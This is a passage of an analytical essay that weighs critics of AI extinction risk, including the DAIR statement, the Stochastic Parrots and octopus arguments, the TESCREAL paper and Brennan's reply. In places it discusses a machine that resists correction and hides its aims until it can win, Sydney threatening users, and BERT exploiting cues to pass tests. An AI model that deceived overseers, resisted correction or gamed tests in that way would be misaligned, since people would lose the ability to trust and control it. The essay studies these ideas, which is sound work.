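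Another part of the complaint is that critics base their dismissal on claims about people. Without its six sentences on motives, ideology and hype, the statement still has the words "fantasized" and "imaginary", but no grounds for either. Those six sentences don't give any grounds for thinking the risk is unreal either. The four never argue that it must be unreal because longtermists believe in it. They take it as known that the risk is unreal, and bring in longtermism to explain why the Institute would write such a letter. This is a lesser fault than attacking the speaker instead of the argument, but it gives a worried reader no more reason to relax.

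### Longtermism, profit and the funding of academics

Two sentences of the DAIR statement, less than a seventh of its words, are about longtermism. The critics give no source for their description of the Institute, and nothing in the letter is about posthumans, space or digital people. The letter also doesn't depend on longtermism, since the Institute worries about jobs, propaganda and loss of control, which would all affect people now alive.

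The four also write that they are "dismayed" at how many computing professionals signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of those professionals why they had signed, emailing 143 early signatories, hearing from 37 and interviewing 21. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter suggest, and hardly anyone had signed in the hope of an actual six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them that he "disagreed with almost every line". Many had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and environmental damage, and overlap a good deal with the list in the DAIR statement.

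This paper was written for an MIT course and wasn't peer reviewed, and the people who answered may not be typical signatories. Nor does it refute the ideology claim, which was about the Institute rather than the people who signed the letter. But it suggests that the critics had more allies among the signatories than they realized.

Surprisingly, the DAIR statement doesn't mention the Musk Foundation's funding of the Institute. PC Gamer reports that the foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor. Critics who wanted to discredit the letter through its backers could have opened with that. The statement uses the word "profit" three times, always in connection with what AI companies do to make money.

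The remark about academics comes closest to a claim about motive, but it poorly explains why academics signed the pause letter, because researchers who depend on technology companies for money have a reason not to ask those companies to stop. The critics may not have meant it as an explanation, though. They are discussing who should make decisions about AI, and financial dependence is a normal reason to exclude someone from a decision.

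### Imagined, hypothetical, fantasized, imaginary

The DAIR statement calls the digital minds "imagined" and "imaginary," the risks "hypothetical," and the apocalypse "fantasized." The difference in wording matters because the statement has a reason for calling the minds imaginary but gives none for dismissing the risks.

The Institute had written that labs were racing to "develop and deploy" ever more powerful digital minds. Companies can only deploy systems that exist, so this is partly a claim about the systems of March 2023, and the critics reply that those systems have no minds. Their reason is in Stochastic Parrots. Many people in AI safety would agree with them, or would say that it makes no difference whether the systems have minds. Struckman and Kupiec quote an earlier explanation by the Institute that the danger comes "not from AI's potential malevolence or consciousness, but from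 its competence". By that standard "minds" was a poor choice of word, and the critics were right to attack it. But the Institute's questions about being outsmarted and replaced would have been just as strong if it had written "systems" instead.

"Hypothetical" is accurate but uninformative, because every risk is hypothetical until the harm happens. Engineers inspect dams that have never burst. "Fantasized" is stronger, because it implies that somebody made the danger up. The critics apply it to both utopia and apocalypse, so they are as scornful of the hopes for AI as of the fears, but they give no reason to think that either is impossible or even unlikely.

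Throughout, the DAIR statement contrasts the imagined danger with harms that are "very real and very present". This is persuasive rhetoric, but the existence of one harm isn't evidence against another. The Future of Life Institute lists discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage among the harms of AI in its FAQs, and writes that the challenges are not mutually exclusive. The critics could reply that the pause letter itself should have made this clear.

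### What Stochastic Parrots says about meaning

A language model is a program that engineers train on an enormous amount of writing to predict which word, or piece of a word, is missing or comes next. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean.

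"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that machines seem intelligent because of how readers interpret text. When people talk, they guess what the other person believes and wants, and use those guesses to work out what the words mean. They can't switch this habit off when the words come from a machine, so they imagine a speaker and find the text coherent, although the machine didn't intend to tell them anything. A fluent reply is therefore weak evidence of a mind, because readers would make sense of it whether or not a mind had produced it.

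The claim that the machine has no access to meaning comes from *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller. They define form as anything one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with a communicative intent, which is something a speaker can use the expression to get across. Understanding an expression, in their account, is working out the intent. They argue that a program trained only on text is given expressions but never intents, so it cannot learn meaning, even in principle.

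Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. This works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar-looking messages, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a stick is. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

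Bender and colleagues also cite experimental evidence. BERT, another language model of the time, had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When other researchers added altered items so that certain giveaway words no longer pointed to the right answer, its score fell to chance. A similar change to a test of whether one sentence follows from another pushed its score well below chance. BERT had been picking up accidental cues, and they write that such a model can "cheat its way through" a test of understanding.

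Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training data also included photographs, or signals of whether a conversation had succeeded. They also accept that text can contain a little of this extra information. Published code, for instance, often includes tests that pair an input with the correct output, and a learner equipped to recognize those tests could use them to learn what the code does. How far the argument applied to GPT-4 was therefore already debatable in 2023, since OpenAI had built it to handle images as well as text. Bender (2023) kept to the original argument in *ChatGP-why*, a talk she gave six months after the pause letter. She asked her audience to imagine being shut in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time but no pictures and no words in any other language. She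 argued that they could learn Thai only by using strategies that bring in outside information.

### What it says about risk, and which premise it could touch

Bender and colleagues start with the environment. They cite an estimate that training one large model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. They worry that models absorb prejudice from the internet and pass it on, that larger models are more likely to leak personal information from their training data, and that extremists could use models to fill recruitment forums with fake supporters. One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation turned his Facebook post "good morning" into "attack them". Towards the end, they warn that systems built to imitate humans believably carry a "risk of extreme harms".

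In all these cases, people do the harm by trusting a machine too much or misusing it, or by building it carelessly. A machine acting against people doesn't come up. That isn't an omission, since the paper isn't about extinction. (In the DAIR statement they also claim to have proposed watermarking in the paper. What they did in 2021 was ask whether it could be done.)

Bender and Koller's paper does not undermine premise (1a), that a machine could in principle surpass people at taking over the world. They call human-like understanding of language a "grand challenge" for AI and think that language models may turn out to be components of an eventual solution, so they are not claiming that it is impossible.

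The argument could seriously weaken premise (1b). The Institute's evidence that AI was approaching human ability was GPT-4's performance. If language models do well on tests by exploiting cues that don't carry over to the world, then rising scores are weak evidence of how soon a dangerous machine will arrive. Bender and Koller compare research to climbing a hill, where every step up feels like progress even though it may be the wrong hill. Someone who accepts this argument could reasonably expect dangerous AI to be much further off than the letter implies.

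The argument also bears on premise (2), about the machine's goals. If a program's sentences express no intentions, a chatbot that writes about wanting to be free hasn't revealed a goal. The critics hint at this when they write that inflated language "misattributes agency", but they don't develop the point.

### Can a machine be dangerous without understanding anything?

The critics' best argument is that a machine trying to take power would constantly meet situations nobody had written about, because people would keep changing what they did to stop it. Bender and Koller's octopus fails in such situations. It can manage small talk, where any coherent reply will do, but it can't help with the bear, which requires connecting words to things and working out something new. Bender and Koller add that people never stop producing new thoughts about a changing world, so an octopus that relied on patterns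 would have to memorize infinitely many messages and replies. If this is right, a machine that lacked understanding would be too incompetent to defeat humanity.

The best reply comes from the same paper. By 2020, researchers had built systems that learned to translate between two languages from separate collections of text in each, with no example translations. Bender and Koller admit that if these systems became as good as ordinary translation programs, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. They may well be right, but one could say the same about persuading a voter, breaking into a computer or planning a robbery. If a machine can learn to do all of these without understanding, its lack of understanding doesn't protect people from it.

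So the critics have to choose what "understanding" means. It may mean having intentions and grasping other people's, as in the definition. A machine could lack that and still be good at everything that matters for taking power. Or it may mean being able to cope with the world, as in the bear example. A machine that lacked that ability would not pose this danger, but finding out whether a given machine lacks it takes experiments, not a proof from the nature of training data, particularly when companies also train their systems on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers. Chatbots have since become much better at questions like A's, which makes the critics' claim harder to defend under the second meaning but doesn't affect it under the first.

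The octopus example isn't comforting, because the octopus understands nothing, yet it takes over the only line of communication and deceives A, who depends on it and is eaten. Bender and Koller gave the octopus loneliness as a motive, which a language model need not have, and A dies because of the octopus's incompetence rather than its skill. Still, Stochastic Parrots is about machines that do serious harm without understanding anything, so it can't consistently treat lack of understanding as a guarantee of safety, and it doesn't. The misuse route to extinction, in which people use AI to design a weapon, doesn't require the machine to understand anything either.

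Philosophers had much the same argument about goals in the comments on *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous that reprinted the letter. Marcus Arvan argued that it doesn't matter whether a machine really has goals as long as it behaves as if it does. The ghosts in Pac-Man are simple algorithms that have no goals, but they still threaten the player's character. His real-life example was Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which had surprised its makers by threatening users.

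Derek Bowman asked what it would mean for such a chatbot to succeed. If it declares its love for a user, is it trying to break up his marriage, and how would it find out whether it had? A graduate student made what is probably the best point against Arvan, that a chatbot will act out whatever role the conversation suggests and drop it when the user closes the window. The student wrote that it would be frightening if a machine consistently acted on a goal nobody had asked it to adopt, but that there were no examples of that.

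Arvan answered that a passing urge can cause great harm, as with a psychopath who kills on impulse. That is true of many harms, but the student's test is the right one for the extinction argument. The machine in premise (2) resists correction and may hide its aims until it is strong enough to win, and it can't do that without a lasting goal. The student had said what observation would count against this view, so later experiments could settle the matter.

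The parrots argument is therefore a respectable reason to doubt (1b), and a reason not to take a chatbot's words as evidence for (2), but it doesn't show that AI without understanding is safe. A critic who used it within those limits would be making a premise argument.

### What fits on one page

The four critics wrote about 700 words in about three days. The Institute's letter had posed its largest claims as questions and cited a list of books for the reasoning. Like the letter, the critics' statement focused on what governments should do next, and it was specific about that. It is unreasonable to expect a survey of Bostrom's arguments in such a text, and if short public statements must argue for their premises, the pause letter also falls short.

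The 2023 DAIR statement also calls it dangerous to be distracted by an AI apocalypse and asks people to direct their concern elsewhere. This advice needs a reason, even if it is only that today's harms matter so much more that a real risk of extinction can wait. The statement doesn't give one, though a sentence or two would have been enough.

The DAIR statement had room for an argument about how soon AI could match people. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Mark Alfano, wrote a reply to the letter that is shorter than the statement and just as scornful. He complained of hype, mocked the allusions to AGI and longtermism, and said that the real danger was losing control to the ultra-wealthy. But he also gave two reasons to doubt that language models would soon be able to do every job. They need enormous amounts of human writing, which he thought had nearly run out, and written text captures only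 part of language. Either reason may turn out to be wrong, but both are relevant to the timing.

The DAIR authors had published a better argument than Alfano's in 2021, that language models can pass tests without understanding them. They could have cited that paper to argue that GPT-4's test scores are poor evidence of approaching superhuman ability. Instead, they cited it to say that readers are easily fooled.

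## The TESCREAL paper: a history of ideas and an argument about testing

Gebru and Torres published their paper in a journal, where they had much more room than the four critics had on DAIR's website. They used it to answer a different question: "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" (quoted in Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). A good answer would explain why people want to build AGI, but it wouldn't settle whether AGI could kill everyone.

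In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Gebru and Torres first argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They then ask why so many people in AI nevertheless treat building it as an unquestioned goal, and answer that the values behind the goal come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres consider building AGI bad engineering and use the history to explain why people pursue it, so the history gives no reason to think that AGI would be harmless.

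The evidence in the TESCREAL paper suits a history of ideas. According to Jaiswal, the paper draws on the writings of leading figures in the AGI movement, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism. This material can't show whether a machine can outthink people or what goals it would have.

### From eugenics to the AI companies

Globaia's field guide cites the paper by section number, which makes the paper's order easy to follow. Gebru and Torres open with the early history of AI and the competing definitions of AGI. Section 3 is about eugenics, section 4 about the seven movements and what they share, and section 5 about how AGI got its name and its funders. Section 6 covers utopia, apocalypse and four kinds of harm. The testing argument appears in the abstract and again in section 6.1, after the history. Sections 3 to 5 are mostly history,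 though the section numbers don't show how much of the paper's length they take up.

Eugenics sought to improve humanity by controlling heredity. In what Gebru and Torres call its first wave, eugenicists encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and tried to stop the "unfit" from having any. California forcibly sterilized people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany modelled its own programme on California's. The second wave developed around genetic engineering. Its supporters want to change people directly, within one generation, and present this as a free choice.

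The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics and transhumanism. In 1957 he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself" and called this idea transhumanism. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres trace the other six TESCREAL movements from transhumanism. The table follows Globaia's simplified definitions.

| Movement | Central belief | Starting point | Leading figures |
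|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something better than human | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit through technology and free markets | 1988 | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast to comprehend | 1991 | Ray Kurzweil |
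| Cosmism (modern) | Posthuman descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | 2010 | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and many members think AI matters most | 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | 2011 | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Late 2010s | Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill |

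In a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres described how the acronym came about. Whenever they mentioned Bostrom in their draft, they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, was close to Goertzel, had helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organization. Doing this for every person made the paper unmanageable, so the acronym began as a way to save words.

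Gebru and Torres then name four properties that the seven movements share. The first is common roots and overlapping membership. The second is an eschatology, a doctrine about the final fate of humanity, that offers both a paradise and an apocalypse. The third is that the discriminatory attitudes of the first eugenicists persist, along with a fixation on IQ. The fourth is that the movements have great influence, because billionaires including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have put tens of billions of dollars into them.

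Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and their examples fit the phrase well. Bostrom wrote that doom is the default outcome of an AGI with the wrong goals, yet argued that people should build one with the right goals. OpenAI warned in 2023 that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised unlimited intelligence and energy before the end of the decade. The utopian story makes AGI worth building, and the apocalyptic story gives a reason to let only the right people build it.

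At the Truthdig event, Gebru applied this to Musk, who she said warns of apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company. She said he announced his own AI company the day after the pause letter. Globaia's timeline, which follows the paper, puts the announcement three months after the letter. Her point about his consistency still holds, but it is a claim about one signatory's motives.

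The four harms come last. Companies build "unscoped" systems, which have no defined job, and these systems use enormous resources. The makers of LAION-5B, a set of five billion images for training image generators, had to take it down after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly check data on this scale. Big models can also take resources from small ones. The technology chief of Lesan AI, which translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the big models perform poorly in those languages.

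The third harm is that companies evade responsibility by describing their systems as if they were people. The systems depend on workers such as the Kenyans who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. The fourth is that companies racing towards AGI can call themselves "AI safety" organizations and so avoid blame for the harm they already do. Gebru and Torres quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". They describe the AGI apocalypse as hypothetical, but all four harms could occur even if the danger were real.

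### Why nobody could test AGI

The testing argument is the only engineering argument in the paper. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- (T1) Engineers can show that a system is safe only by testing it against a defined use.
- (T2) AGI has no defined use, because its builders want it to do any task in any circumstances.
- (T3) So nobody can show by testing that AGI is safe.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-defined, well-scoped systems instead. A translation program for hospitals is one example. Its makers know who will use it and what counts as a mistake, so they can compare its translations with good ones and decide whether it is ready to use.

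The TESCREAL paper's claim that a system can't be tested for safety without a defined use is mostly right, but there are exceptions. A maker of extension leads can't list everything people will plug into them, so it tests how much current a lead can carry and prints the limit on the label. A developer could similarly test an AI system for particular dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, whatever its intended use. Gebru and Torres could answer that electric current is a single quantity, while nobody has a complete list of what a general AI system might do. Passing such tests would show only that the system lacks the dangerous abilities the testers thought of.

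The strength of T2 depends on how AGI is defined. Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, defines it as a computer system that equals or exceeds the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated person. Examiners already test such people for work as doctors and pilots by sampling their abilities and restricting what they may do until they pass. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes AGI as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". T2 is much stronger under this definition, because nobody could fairly sample "any environment".

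Gebru and Torres's example is weaker than their argument. In 2022 Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model it advertised as able to summarize academic papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". Meta withdrew it after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. No one can test a claim as open-ended as "and more". But users found these failures within three days, so Meta could presumably have found them too. This suggests that Meta tested Galactica badly, which is a different problem from a system that no one could test well.

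Jaiswal also quotes them calling current systems "unscoped and thus unsafe". The "thus" goes a little too far, because an untested system may still be safe. T3 implies that nobody knows whether AGI is safe, and for a bridge or a medicine that would be enough reason to keep the public away from it.

### Which side the testing argument helps

The argument about testing is an argument about danger, although AI safety writers accuse the paper of dismissing danger. It is also compatible with the extinction argument. Häggström's premise (2) is that the machine's goals may turn out very different from human values unless the builders make sure that they fit. If T3 is true, the builders can't rely on testing, the most obvious way to make sure. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would make testing harder still, since a machine might behave well only until the tests were over.

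The support is only partial, because T3 gives no reason to expect that a machine would have lasting goals, and it has no bearing on whether machines could surpass people at taking power (1a) or do so soon (1b). A person can consistently believe that nobody will ever build AGI and that nobody could test it if somebody did.

Gebru and Torres do offer an argument about timing. Jaiswal reports their observation that earlier attempts to build AGI have largely failed, and Globaia notes that they recount the "AI winters" that followed the collapse of grand promises. A record of failure is a reason to doubt (1b), so under a strict sorting rule this counts as a premise argument. It isn't a strong one, because inventors also had a long record of failing to build aeroplanes in 1902, the year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

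The testing argument is strongest against people who want to build AGI and say they can make it safe. Part of the AI safety movement criticizes the same people as Gebru and Torres do. The essay Keep The Future Human urges people not to build uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, and argues that "Tool AI" could provide almost everything people want. Its reason is the fear that machines will supplant humanity, which Gebru and Torres would see as closely tied to the enthusiasm for AGI, but its practical advice is similar to theirs.

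### Does the history make one bundle?

"The TESCREAL Bundle" argues that the movements form a single bundle because they have a common origin in eugenics and share members, funders and attitudes. It also argues that this bundle drives the race to build AGI.

The case that transhumanism descends from eugenics is good, because Huxley belonged to both movements and was open about the connection. The case is weaker for the later movements in the acronym. Globaia lists a link to eugenics for each movement, taken from the paper. For rationalism, the link is an obsession with IQ. For effective altruism, it is a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on people. For longtermism, it is Bostrom's remark that even a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind". These links may all be damning, but they are evidence of similar attitudes, which can arise without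 a shared origin, and effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty.

Gebru half conceded this at the Truthdig event. She said that transhumanism runs through the first four movements, but that the other three, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, don't have to be transhumanist, though longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She saw a utilitarian wish to maximize something in all seven. Torres replied that utilitarianism has influenced all these movements, but that nobody has to be a utilitarian to be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist. By their own account, then, members of the bundle need not share a belief in transhumanism or utilitarianism. The seven movements can still resemble each other enough to be grouped together, but it is risky to infer what somebody believes from membership in one of them.

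The evidence of shared membership is much better, at least for the leaders. Bostrom belongs to several of the movements by any definition, and Yudkowsky was an active Extropian before he founded the rationalist blog LessWrong. The funding is equally well documented. Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early investor in DeepMind. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year or so, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist donor. Some ties are weaker. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder, under Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director advises xAI.

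Even strong evidence about leaders doesn't show what ordinary members believe. It also leaves out some of the people who matter most to the argument about extinction. Gebru and Torres agreed at Truthdig that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had not belonged to the bundle. Torres, who was once active in the longtermist movement, recalled how hard its members had struggled to get both scientists to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru said that Bengio had talked to Tegmark and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode", and wondered whether scientists take up such views in order to feel important. She offered no evidence for an answer, though the question may be fair. If Hinton and Bengio resisted the idea for years before accepting it, the history of the people who held it first can't fully explain why they changed their minds.

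Gebru and Torres found evidence of ugly attitudes. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists both nuclear war and "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a scoring system at the Centre for Effective Altruism that would have taken points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded them only above 120. The system also favoured work on AI over work on poverty or climate. It is better evidence than a stray remark because an organization designed it.

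Gebru and Torres claim that discriminatory attitudes are pervasive in these movements. Torres told the Truthdig audience that once you start looking for such attitudes, "they sort of pop up everywhere", but people who search for examples usually find them. To show that the attitudes are pervasive, somebody would have to survey the members, or at least run the same search on another group of wealthy, highly educated people. The examples are still enough to make one wary of letting the leaders decide what counts as a good future. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses the genealogy for this purpose, and argues that the humanity these movements promise to liberate doesn't include Black and marginalized people. That criticism would be just as serious if the risk of extinction were real.

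The last step, that the bundle drives the race, is plausible for the early years. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007, and Gebru was struck to find that he wanted "transhuman AGI" as a step towards posthumans. DeepMind and OpenAI had founders and funders with similar hopes. The bundle explains less about later investment. Microsoft reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, and a company could find that growth attractive without any theory of the posthuman. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, David Wood writes that abstract longtermist considerations don't guide the daily decisions of people who build new technology. He relies only on his own experience, but Gebru herself lists maximizing profit among the very old ideas behind the dangers of today's systems.

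Even if every step held, the bundle couldn't explain why people believe in the risk of extinction, because its adherents disagree about it. Torres divides them into accelerationists and "doomers", and says that both imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies but disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everybody. If people with the same ideology reach opposite conclusions about the risk, something else must account for the difference, most obviously their view of premises (1b) and (2).

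### Brennan's objections

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle* is an essay by Ozy Brennan in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan first acknowledges that the acronym gives outsiders a name they need for the assumptions shared by people with opposing views on AI. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI have blood on their hands. But both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

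Brennan's first objection is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held all of them. Brennan writes that it isn't uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Wood makes a similar point, that concepts such as transhumanism and longtermism each cover a variety of views. Neither gives figures, but it doesn't take many examples to refute a claim about everyone. None of Häggström's premises mentions posthumans or space, so a person could believe them and nothing else in the acronym.

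Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Brennan uses the mild definition of longtermism, which counts the far future as one of the most important considerations. Someone who accepts only this version can still put malaria first. Torres, writing in Truthdig, described longtermism as the view that the value of present actions depends "almost entirely" on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill defended something like Torres's version in 2019, when they wrote that for some purposes one may ignore all the effects of an action in its first 100 or even 1,000 years.

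The second objection is that the real dispute is factual. Whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. Longtermism might even make climate change more urgent. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist who accepts that estimate should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they believe other dangers are greater.

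This is right as long as the probability is fairly high. If it is tiny, the argument depends almost entirely on the philosophy, because only a vast number of future people could make such a small chance worth worrying about. Brennan says that no significant number of people reason this way, and that philosophers treat Pascal's mugging as a paradox to solve. But Gebru recalls that more than ten years before the Truthdig event, someone just back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence made preventing it the most important task, because so many people might live in the future. Although one conversation doesn't show how common the reasoning was, this one shows why she connects the fear of AI with longtermism, and why people who now put the risk at 16 to 20 percent or more may seem to her to be the same people giving a different number.

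Torres has also argued that longtermism is dangerous because people who expect a paradise may justify anything to reach it. Torres cites Yudkowsky's question of whether it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let an unfathomable number of people each get a speck in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. Bankman-Fried committed an enormous fraud, but effective altruists condemned it. This exchange is about whether a movement is dangerous, and both sides could concede every point without changing their view on whether AI could kill everyone.

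Brennan says that Torres's concern is personal, since Torres used to be a longtermist philosopher, and later turns to what Torres wants. In 2021 Torres called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature. Brennan points out that many disabled people would die without technology, and mentions premature babies in intensive care and people who need ventilators. The essay concludes that Torres can reject the whole bundle out of hand because Torres rejects technological progress. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated their view. Even so, that conclusion is an ideology claim of the kind that AI safety writers complain about. It also conflicts with the second objection, because Brennan first says that the disagreement is about facts but ends by saying that it is "entirely and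 exclusively" about what utopia should look like.

Brennan's two main objections do not depend on the passages about Torres's past and wishes. The objections are mostly to Torres's other writings, as Brennan says in a note, and the essay does not address the testing argument.

The passages Brennan quotes also show that Torres doesn't find it absurd that technology could end humanity, whatever they think of Häggström's premises. Neither side makes much of this. Explaining the call to halt innovation, Torres wrote that at the current rate of development a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to prevent it. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

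### What Gebru and Torres answer

The paper partly answers the first objection. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres say these ideologies drive the race towards AGI, but accept that some of the people working towards it don't hold them. That answers the objection for an engineer who has never heard of cosmism, but not for an effective altruist who has heard of it, rejects it and is still included in the bundle. In the effective altruist's case, the best answer is the one Gebru gave at Truthdig, that she and Torres made a single acronym because people in these movements go to the same conferences and take part in one another's movements. A network can have effects that its members don't intend, but a claim about the network doesn't show what any one member believes or why.

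Torres also told the Truthdig audience that people can reject longtermism and still care about future generations, and so about climate change and nuclear waste, without any duty to colonize space and create as many people as possible. Torres gave three reasons for having left the movement: reading scholars who weren't white men, finding the arguments in population ethics weaker than Torres had hoped, and learning how utopian movements had turned violent. The second is a substantive philosophical objection to longtermism's values. None of the three is about how likely AI is to kill everyone, so Torres could have left longtermism for these reasons and still thought the danger was real.

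In the summary of a later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres defends the framework by its purpose. Other critics examine the consequences of the AGI race, such as pollution, stolen work and disinformation, while this framework examines its "root causes". That is a reasonable division of labour, and it confirms that the extinction argument was never the main subject. But Torres claims more unity than the Truthdig conversation did, describing the seven ideologies as a single movement dating from the early 1990s, with a single core philosophy, that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. This describes the founders of several AI companies well, but not Yudkowsky, whom the paper counts among the movement's leading figures and who has endorsed military strikes on "rogue" data centres, if necessary, to stop AGI from being built.

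## The AI Con: what its chapter on extinction claims argues

*The AI Con* is a book of nearly 200 pages for general readers, so it has room to criticize the extinction argument in detail, which the DAIR statement did not. Its subject is broader than extinction, though. Bender and Hanna want to help the public and decision-makers "become resistant to hype". They use "hype" to mean, roughly, promoting a product until people feel they must buy it or invest in it to avoid missing out. Most of the book is about particular uses of AI, with chapters on work, on social services, and on art, journalism and science.

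Chapter 6, subtitled "AI Doomers, AI Boosters, and Why None of That Makes Sense", deals with extinction. Doomers fear that AI will kill everyone, and boosters expect it to bring abundance. In the UK edition the chapter runs from page 137 to page 162, about 13 percent of the main text, and it also covers the boosters and AI's effect on the climate. This is a reasonable share for a book about hype. The chapter is about as long as a journal article, so lack of space can't excuse anything it leaves out, as it might in a newspaper column.

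Bender and Hanna also deny outright that AI could cause human extinction, so they should give readers a reason. The back cover's answer to whether AI is going to take over the world is "no". In *Beyond the Hype*, their own summary of the book, they head one of their five points "AI is not going to kill us all, but climate change might".

### The opening pages

The book begins with p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will kill everyone. In late 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests at a forum in Washington for theirs. The guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and civil rights groups, and their answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna write that such estimates are "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They suspect that the numbers appeal to powerful people who like to imagine themselves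 as heroes, and they call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps the public from seeing the harm AI does every day.

The guests' estimates ranged from 0 to 90 percent, which suggests that they had no shared method for arriving at a number. Bender and Hanna could have made more of that. But the probability isn't necessarily small just because nobody knows how to calculate it.

The AI Con then describes people whom AI has already harmed. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a theft. They held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. Teenagers use apps to make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and the Israeli military used a system called The Gospel to choose targets in Gaza much faster.

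This opening has just under 50 sentences. About 20 describe present harms, about ten concern motives, hype or distraction, and none gives a reason to doubt a premise of the extinction argument. The mix is much like the DAIR statement's.

### Chapter 6, passage by passage

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes through chapter 6 step by step in *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review that quotes the book often. Readers have copied more passages onto Goodreads' *The AI Con Quotes*. That page doesn't give chapter numbers, but several passages clearly belong to the same discussion. The table follows the order of the argument and shows which kinds of passage the chapter contains, but not how much of the chapter each kind takes up. "Alignment" is the work of making an AI system's goals fit human values.

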